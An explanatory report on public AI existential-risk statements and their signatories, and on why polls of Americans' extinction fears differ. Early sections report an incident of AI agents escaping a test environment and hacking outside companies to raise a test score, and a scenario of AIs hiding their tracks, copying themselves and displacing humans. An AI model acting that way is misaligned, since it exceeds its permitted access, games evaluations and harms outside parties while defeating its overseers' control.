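# Public Perception of AI Existential Risk and Why Non-Specialists Sign Safety Statements

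## The public statements and who signed them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. Humanity could lose control without anyone dying, if machines permanently took over the important decisions. Since 2023, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have warned of this risk in a series of short public statements. The signatories now include a prince, a retired admiral, evangelical leaders and several actors. Many are non-specialists, meaning people without professional training in AI. The term includes experts in other fields, such as climate scientists and former nuclear regulators.

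### How AI might cause a catastrophe

Most of the warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though the mathematician I. J. Good was writing about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gave the example of a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people.

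*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains the two processes combined in the usual account of how this could go wrong. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over designing and training their successors, and each generation may build the next faster than people could. Misalignment is a gap between what developers intended and what a system aims at or does, and it may not show until the system has more ability or more freedom to act. The fear is that a system with the wrong goals will help build a far more capable one before anyone notices, and that by then people will be unable to understand or stop it.

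Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has sketched one scenario in which AIs displace humans without hating them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduces it. In the scenario, future AIs learn to hide their tracks, copy themselves and raise their own intelligence. They then run automated factories whose robots build more factories and data centres, until these cover the continents and leave no room for people. Other researchers worry more about AIs that obey, because a handful of company leaders would then command them.

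In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed a small real case of misalignment. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is far from extinction, and even specialists rely on personal judgment to estimate how likely AI is to cause that. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Tegmark told CBS News that an unrestrained race would make loss of control in the next few decades much more likely than not.

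### The Pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, organised the first of the three main statements, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and known as the Pause letter. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter was longer than the later statements. It covered propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control of civilisation, and called for new regulators, watermarking of AI output, and liability for harm.

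The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature and hundreds of others to 29 March in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Fortune (2023) put the early list at 1,100 prominent technologists and AI researchers, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) soon counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signatories. By August 2026, the letter had 31,810 signatures.

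### The CAIS statement, May 2023

Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no policy or deadline, which allowed people who had not signed the Pause letter to sign it, as Fortune (2023) noted on the day of release, 30 May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the earlier letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he signed this one, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed, according to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

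CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories at release. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, headed the list, which also included people from outside the field. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives the full list, divided into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes a former prime minister of Nepal, a former president of Estonia, two members of the House of Lords, an Apollo astronaut, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a German television news anchor, an official of the World Council of Churches, the musician Grimes and the actor Ramy Youssef. It also includes Altman and many other technology executives, so the size of the group doesn't show how many non-specialists signed.

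### The Superintelligence Statement, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute released another statement, the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until both scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. A preamble lists the reasons for concern, beginning with economic obsolescence, followed by loss of freedom, dignity and control, then national security, and finally human extinction.

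The October launch date is correct. Fortune (2025) covered the launch that day, and the institute's newsletter confirms the date. Two of the institute's web pages give other dates. Its copy of the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated 27 March 2026, and its index of open letters gives 22 September 2025.

The total number of signatures is harder to establish, but "more than 71,000" is a safe description. Diario Extra's *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial* reported more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities on the list at launch. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, records that the institute was advertising more than 15,000 signatures by that evening and almost 65,000 by the end of the month.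 The institute's later figures differ. On 26 July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while on 3 August the institute's main website showed 134,015. The main website had shown the same number in June, so signatures added after 26 July can't explain the difference, and the institute gives no reason for it beside either figure.

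What set this list apart was its professional range:

- **Clergy and religious advisers:** the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.
- **Officers and security officials:** Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.
- **Broadcasters:** the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.
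- **Actors and musicians:** Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Kate Bush and will.i.am.
- **Royalty:** Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.
- **Politicians:** the former Irish president Mary Robinson and seven former members of the US Congress.

Hinton, Bengio and other AI scientists signed as well, as did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

A few people from the churches and the entertainment business had already signed in 2023, so the change between the 2023 and 2025 statements is partly in which signatories the organisers publicised. The headline of the 2023 CAIS press release began "Top AI Scientists Warn". The Future of Life Institute's 2025 headline gave faith leaders, policymakers and artists the same prominence as scientists.

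By March 2026, whole organisations were signing. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute helped to coordinate, has the backing of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the Congress of Christian Leaders. It is a much broader document. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* describes its 34 principles, which range from labelling AI-generated content to criminal liability for executives.

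### The insiders' letter, July 2026

While the outside coalition grew, employees of the AI companies published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported it. The signatories warn that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. More than 1,100 people had signed on the first day, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories on 2 August.

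Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign, so this is the only statement for which the share of eligible people who signed can be estimated. A tally taken on the evening of the launch and quoted by thezvi listed 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Based on LinkedIn headcounts, these were 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of staff. Many senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

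Unlike most of the clergy and actors who signed in 2025, the insiders know the technology at first hand and have a commercial stake in it. They also asked for less. Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, and the researchers John Schulman, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan all signed the CAIS sentence about extinction in 2023. The letter they signed in 2026 does not contain the word "extinction". Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks the vagueness was deliberate and correct because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger.

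### What a signature commits a person to

None of these statements binds its signatories. Musk signed the Pause letter and later launched an AI laboratory, xAI. Altman and Amodei signed the CAIS statement and kept building more powerful models, which the statement does not rule out.

Signing a statement does not necessarily mean agreeing with all of it. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the Pause letter in consultation with a few experts, including Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign, and the institute said openly that not all of them agreed with it completely. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports similar reservations about the insiders' letter. Danny Sawyer of Google called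 deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

People can even sign the same 30 words and read them differently. In the press release for the Superintelligence Statement, Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence. Further down, Russell says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. So a signature on this statement shows at most that the signer accepts a conditional prohibition. That person may think extinction unlikely and care mainly about jobs or human dignity. A signature on the CAIS statement is better evidence of concern about extinction, but it doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is or what remedy they favor.

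Critics have faulted the statements for their lack of detail. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) newsletter, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that the Superintelligence Statement didn't explain how a moratorium would work, while the blogger Scott Alexander defended statements of consensus as a way to spur people to work out the details. Ball later joined OpenAI and signed the insiders' letter. The organisers described a more modest aim than proposing a policy. Both CAIS and the Future of Life Institute wrote that they wanted to create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing and knows that everyone else knows it. A scientist who worries in private may keep quiet if she believes she is alone, and a public list of her colleagues' names removes that reason to keep quiet.

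### Invited names and open petitions

The large signature totals combine invited signatories with people who signed an open petition. For an invited list, organisers approach particular people before the launch and publish their names and titles. The list depends on whom they asked as well as who agreed, and outsiders don't learn who refused. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* treats the presence of Bannon and Beck as an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Donald Trump's political movement. Anyone with an email address can sign an open petition, so its total depends heavily on how many people the campaign reached. It can't substitute for a poll because it doesn't count people who disagree.

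The Superintelligence Statement lists several hundred signatories at the top, including scientists, clergy and royalty, and tens of thousands more below them. There is no published breakdown of the larger group by profession. The Future of Life Institute checks every published signature through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review, but it labels people "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have declared their support in public. It had already tightened its procedures after pranksters added false names to the Pause letter.

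The newest campaign, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* from autumn 2026, relies on a petition alone. It calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Its public representatives are online video creators who have more than 300 million subscribers in total, by the campaign's count. CAIS is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The form includes a postal code field so that each signature can go to the signer's representative.

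## How polls ask about extinction and why their results differ

Polls from 2026 put the share of Americans who fear that AI will wipe out humanity anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters. Changes in opinion probably explain only a small part of that spread. The pollsters asked about different things, offered different answer choices, and used different cutoffs for counting someone as worried.

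### Four polls and their questions

The lowest figure comes from the US magazine The Argument, whose *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In a September poll by the London firm Public First for the news outlet Politico, 63% of US adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. A slightly older poll by Yahoo and the polling company YouGov falls in between, at 53%, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025).

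| Poll | Date | Sample | What people judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% |
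| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

Only the Yahoo/YouGov statement in the table is verbatim. The others follow the published summaries.

The polls with weaker wording report higher figures. The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, while Quinnipiac asked whether respondents were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" humanity's survival, a threat that humanity could face and defeat. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% would have to tell The Argument that it is unlikely. She might well tell Politico that the risk is moderate, and she could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. Her answers are consistent, but she counts as unafraid in one poll and afraid in two. The same applies to some specialists, because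 a 10% chance of everyone dying within a decade is alarming even though it means that extinction in that period is unlikely.

Quinnipiac's 73% also covers more than one kind of fear. When Quinnipiac asked in the same poll which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Some of the 73% may have had a war or a terrorist in mind rather than machines that escape human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in the same month, most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Harming people is much less severe than ending humanity, so that result doesn't belong in the same series.

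The polls' dates are unlikely to be the main explanation for the gap. The Argument polled before OpenAI's agents escaped and before AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September, but Yahoo and YouGov had found 53% seven months before The Argument found 27%. For timing to be the main explanation, fear would have had to halve by June and then more than double by September. Answers to a question that YouGov repeats have moved much less. The share of Americans who were "very" or "somewhat" concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race was 46% in April 2023, 36% in late 2024 according to MarketingProfs, and 43% in June 2025 according to YouGov (2025).

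### What sampling error can explain

The result from a random sample differs from the true figure because chance decides who is in the sample. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the sample size. The margin is widest when p is 0.5. For the 2,064 people in the Politico poll, that maximum is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,064) = 0.0216, or about 2.2 percentage points, which is the margin Public First published.

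The same formula gives margins of 2.1 points for Politico's 63% and 1.6 points for The Argument's 27%. The margin on the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is 2.6 points here, and the two results differ by 36 points.

Those margins are a little too small because pollsters weight responses, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily and people from over-represented groups less. Uneven weights reduce a sample's precision to that of a smaller one. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which had 1,128 respondents, the simple formula gives a margin of 2.9 points. The weights have a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.851, so by a standard approximation the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 0.851², or 1.72. The margin grows by the square root of that, 1.31, to the 3.8 points that YouGov published.

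Random samples need weights too. In a survey of 1,320 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), weighting raises the margin of error from 2.7 points to about 3.5. Politico's published margin of 2.2 points matches the formula for an unweighted random sample, which suggests that it doesn't account for weighting. Even if both polls' margins were a third larger, the 36-point difference would have a margin of about 3.5 points.

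### One set of answers, four possible headlines

The Politico poll can yield very different figures depending on which answers a writer adds together. *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, from the Russian news agency Interfax, gives the full breakdown: 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate risk, 15% a very small risk, and 7% no risk, while 15% could not answer.

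| Answers added together | Total |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Almost certain or significant | 37% |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% |
| Any risk at all, even a very small one | 78% |

All four totals are correct, but they support different claims. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day." Taken literally, that sentence fits 78% better, since people who see a very small risk also think it could happen. If it is meant to describe people who see a serious danger, 37% would be the better number. The Polish site Interia, in *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, reported that 63% see a "serious threat", which counts everyone who answered "moderate" as seeing a serious one. Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified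 of AI*, went further by presenting an estimate of risk as an emotion. The Express Tribune's headline, that a majority "see risk", is closest to the data.

The scale has no option between "very small" and "moderate" for a risk that is small, and none between "significant" and "almost certain" for one that is more likely than not. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% has no good option. Neither does someone who hasn't thought about it much, and "moderate", the most popular answer, is an easy choice for that person.

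"Don't know" answers also affect the results. Excluding the 15% who couldn't answer raises the share seeing at least a moderate risk from 63% to 74%. Almost all of Quinnipiac's respondents gave one of its four answers, and excluding the 2% who didn't leaves the concerned share at about 74%. The match is partly luck, because the questions differ, but it shows that the ten-point gap between the two September polls could come largely from how many people each pollster left undecided.

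Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, says that between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk across the six countries, including the United States. An average of 12% chose "almost certain", compared with 17% of Americans. The United States also had the lowest share who called the risk very small or non-existent, at 22%, compared with as many as 33% elsewhere. Answers to this question vary by about ten points between countries, far less than they vary between American polls that ask different questions.

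### Concern, probability and rank

Three separate measurements tend to get reported as "fear of extinction". Concern is how worried people say they are, perceived probability is how likely they think extinction is, and ranking is how they compare AI with other dangers.

YouGov asked Americans all three kinds of question between June and October 2025. In June, 43% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In August, 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence" when asked for up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction. In October, 53% said it was likely that AI would destroy humanity. YouGov drew all three samples from its own panel, so most of the difference must come from the questions, unless opinion changed sharply between the polls.

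People can worry about something they think improbable, but YouGov's polls did not find concern about AI ending humanity to be clearly higher than its perceived likelihood. Concern was lower in 2025, and the two were nearly equal in an April 2023 poll that asked the same people both questions: 46% were concerned and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. Concern can be higher or lower than perceived likelihood. In the 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

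Even polls that both ask about concern can get quite different results. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Both figures are well below Quinnipiac's 73% for all adults. Two plausible reasons are that Quinnipiac used looser wording, asking about a potential threat to survival instead of the end of humanity, and that few of its respondents were undecided.

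Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that ran its own poll in April 2023, pointed out that "concerned" could refer to how probable people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Its poll therefore asked US adults how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and 72% said little or not at all, while less than 10% said a lot. That question covered every kind of harm from AI, so presumably even fewer worried a lot about extinction. Someone who tells a pollster she is "very concerned" may rarely think about the subject.

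Answers about the probability of extinction depend heavily on the deadline. When Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, 9% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% did within fifty. This comparison is cleaner than most because the same people answered both questions and only the deadline changed. The YouGov question that produced the 44% figure in the same month had no deadline, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future.

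The share of people who name AI is smallest when polls ask them to choose among possible causes of extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause from a short list, 4% chose AI, which came last behind nuclear war (42%), climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic. YouGov's August 2025 poll let people choose up to three causes from a longer list, and 16% chose AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. In Britain, where YouGov has also allowed up to three choices, 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, according to its *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023).

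AI can rank low even if people take the danger seriously. When respondents can pick only one threat, AI could be everyone's second-greatest fear and still score zero, so the 4% and the 44% from April 2023 are compatible. The ranking compares threats, so it is a useful check on the concern questions, which can make almost anything look frightening. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, but 2% chose alien invasion in the 2025 ranking.

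### What happened when YouGov changed the question

YouGov's first poll on extinction, in early April 2023, drew criticism on social media and in the press. It asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race, but only after a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that described the Pause letter and mentioned its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". This is priming, in which an earlier question puts an idea in people's minds and so affects how they answer a later one.

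A few days later YouGov ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the pause question after the extinction questions. It first asked about the chance of humanity ending from any cause, then listed AI beside eight other threats and asked how likely each was to end humanity before asking about concern. The roughly 10% who said AI could not end humanity skipped the concern question.

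In both polls, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned (19% and 27% in the first, 18% and 28% in the second). This is good evidence that the first result wasn't simply caused by the questions asked before it.

The YouGov comparison is weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter, because YouGov made several changes at once and they could have had opposite effects. Removing the Pause letter's warning may have lowered concern, while mentioning the end of humanity at the start of the survey may have raised it. The concern question and its answer options stayed almost the same, but the 2025 and 2026 polls differ in both.

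YouGov did run a wording experiment in the second poll, but on a different question, which asked whether people would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions. Support was 57% for the bare question, 61% when the question cited the technology leaders who had signed the letter, and 60% when it also included the critics' case. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with roughly 333 people per version, each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

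Rethink Priorities also asked about the pause and found 51% support, with 20% neutral. Its question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and included the opposing view. The more balanced wording may explain the difference, or people without a firm view may have chosen the neutral option.

How a pollster describes AI can also affect the results. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and just 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll put that share at 48%. Its researchers suspected that Monmouth's description, which invites people to imagine something hostile, explained the gap, though their own poll had also offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm. The two polls were not a controlled experiment, unlike YouGov's three versions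 of the pause question.

### Agreement bias and opinions formed on the spot

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. It is strongest when the question presents only one side, as in "AI will destroy humanity", and the respondent has no strong view.

The Yahoo/YouGov poll shows signs of it. In that poll, 61% said it was likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", but 63% also said AI was likely to become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 24% called both statements likely, though the two are hard to reconcile. Some of these people may have been unsure and used "somewhat likely" to mean "it might happen". Either way, the 53% who called the destruction of humanity likely can't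 all have meant that it would probably occur.

Poll questions that name both sides reduce the effect of people's tendency to agree with statements. In September 2026 YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect", which gave them no statement to agree with. But a respondent could sensibly call a 5% risk "realistic" without thinking it likely.

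Many people also form their opinion while answering. Rethink Priorities warned that polls on a subject this new and complicated may pick up what it called pseudo-opinions, answers from people who had no real view until they were asked. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 40% of Americans said they understood the issues surrounding AI not very much or not at all. Polls about extinction still include such people in their totals.

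Answers about human extinction are also somewhat inconsistent. Early in its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. The end of humanity from any cause is at least as probable as its end from one particular cause, but people judge the reverse when the particular cause is vivid, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. The poll answers aren't strictly a logical error, because they measure concern rather than probability, but they do suggest that naming a threat raises the worry people report about it.

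In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without mentioning AI, and 41% of Americans were concerned. That is close to the 43% who were concerned about extinction in general in 2023 and the 43% who were concerned about AI in June 2025, so part of the AI figure is probably general pessimism that has little to do with AI. The cause named in the question still matters, because the figures in 2023 ranged from 25% for aliens to 66% for nuclear weapons.

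People may also understate their fear of extinction to avoid looking foolish. Rethink Priorities tested this by asking respondents to guess how many other Americans would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while only 9% of respondents called it that likely themselves. Some respondents could have been hiding their own fear and projecting it onto others, or they could simply have guessed badly. The researchers could not tell which.

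### Online panels and random samples

In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, for example because the pollster picks addresses or phone numbers at random. An opt-in panel is made up of people who signed up to take surveys online. Pollsters that use such panels, such as YouGov, select a group that resembles the population in age, sex, education and so on, then correct the remaining imbalances with weights. The theory behind the margin of error strictly applies only to random samples. Using it for an opt-in panel requires the further assumption that, after weighting, people who join panels think like those who don't.

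Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and used a more elaborate correction called multilevel regression and poststratification. The researchers first estimated how answers varied with characteristics such as age, income, education, party and state. They then predicted the answer for each combination of characteristics and averaged the predictions, weighting each by how common that combination is among US adults. This method can correct for a sample with too many young graduates, but not for a difference between the sample and the public that none of the recorded characteristics captures.

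Online samples could overstate or understate fear of AI. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them, so a panel with too many AI users would overstate concern. In Rethink Priorities' survey, where concern differed by internet use, people who used the internet less often tended to be more concerned, which hints that online samples understate concern. Adjusting for internet use hardly changed the survey's results, but it had no data on the roughly 7% of adults who never go online.

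The type of sample doesn't explain the high numbers of 2026. Quinnipiac, which traditionally has interviewers call randomly dialled phone numbers, got the highest result of the four. Talking to an interviewer may have contributed to that result, because saying "I don't know" aloud is harder than ticking a box.

Some panel respondents also answer carelessly or as a joke. In YouGov's August 2025 ranking, 3% of Americans chose a zombie apocalypse as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. Such answers hardly affect a result of 53%, but a few people clicking at random could account for a good share of a result as small as Rethink Priorities' 4%.

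### Checking a figure before quoting it

Anyone who wants to quote one of these numbers should find the pollster's own release, since news reports often round up both the figure and the verb. Then it is worth checking:

- whether the question asked about concern, likelihood or rank, and whether the outcome was extinction, a threat to survival or some lesser harm;
- which answers went into the total, and how many people said they didn't know;
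- whether the question set a deadline;
- who answered (adults, citizens or registered voters), on what dates, and how the pollster recruited them;
- which questions came just before.

Two polls can show a change in opinion only if these details match. For a single poll, it is safest to report the answers themselves. For example, in an online poll of 2,064 US adults in mid-September 2026, 37% called AI's destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk, 26% called it a moderate risk, and 15% could not say.

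## How concern has changed since 2023 and who is most worried

General worry about AI in the United States jumped in the first half of 2023 and has grown little overall since then. But over that later period, adults under 30 have become much more worried, while people aged 50 to 64 have become less so. Most of this evidence comes from polls that repeat a question about AI in general, so a rise could come from fears about jobs or schools as easily as from fear for humanity's survival.

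### The jump in 2023 and what followed

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 (38%) and early August 2023 (52%).

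Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that Pew changed its wording after the 2021 survey, which had described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. December 2022, when ChatGPT was about two weeks old, is therefore the safer baseline, though it gives almost the same result. By August 2023, Americans had seen GPT-4, the Pause letter and the CAIS statement, and a yearly poll can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products.

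The table gives the percentage of each age group who told Pew they were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Single age groups have wider margins of error than the full sample's 1.8 points, but changes this large are probably not due to chance. They don't necessarily mean that individuals changed their minds. About a quarter of the adults under 30 in 2026 were too young for the 2023 survey.

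Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its yearly survey with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among under-30s, the share was lowest in 2024, at 27%, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew's total barely dipped in those years, perhaps because Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks whether it does more harm than good. Someone can think AI does equal amounts of harm and good, as 52% told Gallup in 2026, and still feel uneasy about it.

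In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of respondents who said AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of that rise came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among respondents with an opinion, the "more harm" share rose from 54% to 62%.

When the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated the question in September 2026, the figure was 53%. Since the March poll, OpenAI's agents had escaped and company leaders had called for a slowdown. These events would not necessarily have raised the figure, because the question is about daily life, which an AI agent breaking into another company's systems hardly affects. Someone could have been far more afraid for humanity in September than in March and still given the same answer.

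The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the best data on whether individuals changed their minds, because it interviewed 1,241 of the same people twice. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 42% expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years when interviewed in February and March, and 39% did in June and July. The average change within individuals was −1.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.1 to +2.3). The survey could detect a real shift, because the center also found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points over the same months. The second round of interviews ended on 19 July, just before OpenAI's disclosure, so it can't show how people reacted to that.

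Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* shows a steadier rise. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. If the earlier poll was about the same size, the margin of error on that difference is roughly four points. Fox counts only strong worry, so a voter who goes from somewhat to very worried changes its figure but may not change Pew's, where she was already counted as concerned.

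A widely reported October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This single result doesn't show whether concern has changed, and similar questions that other pollsters asked before the summer give no sign of a surge. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February, with 16% choosing a "not sure" option, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May.

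### Who is most worried

Worry has risen fastest among young adults, but polls differ on whether they are now the most worried group. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults to rate AI's risk to society on a five-point scale (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Among people aged 18 to 25, 57% chose one of the two highest ratings, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those over 65. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over said AI was developing too fast (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026).

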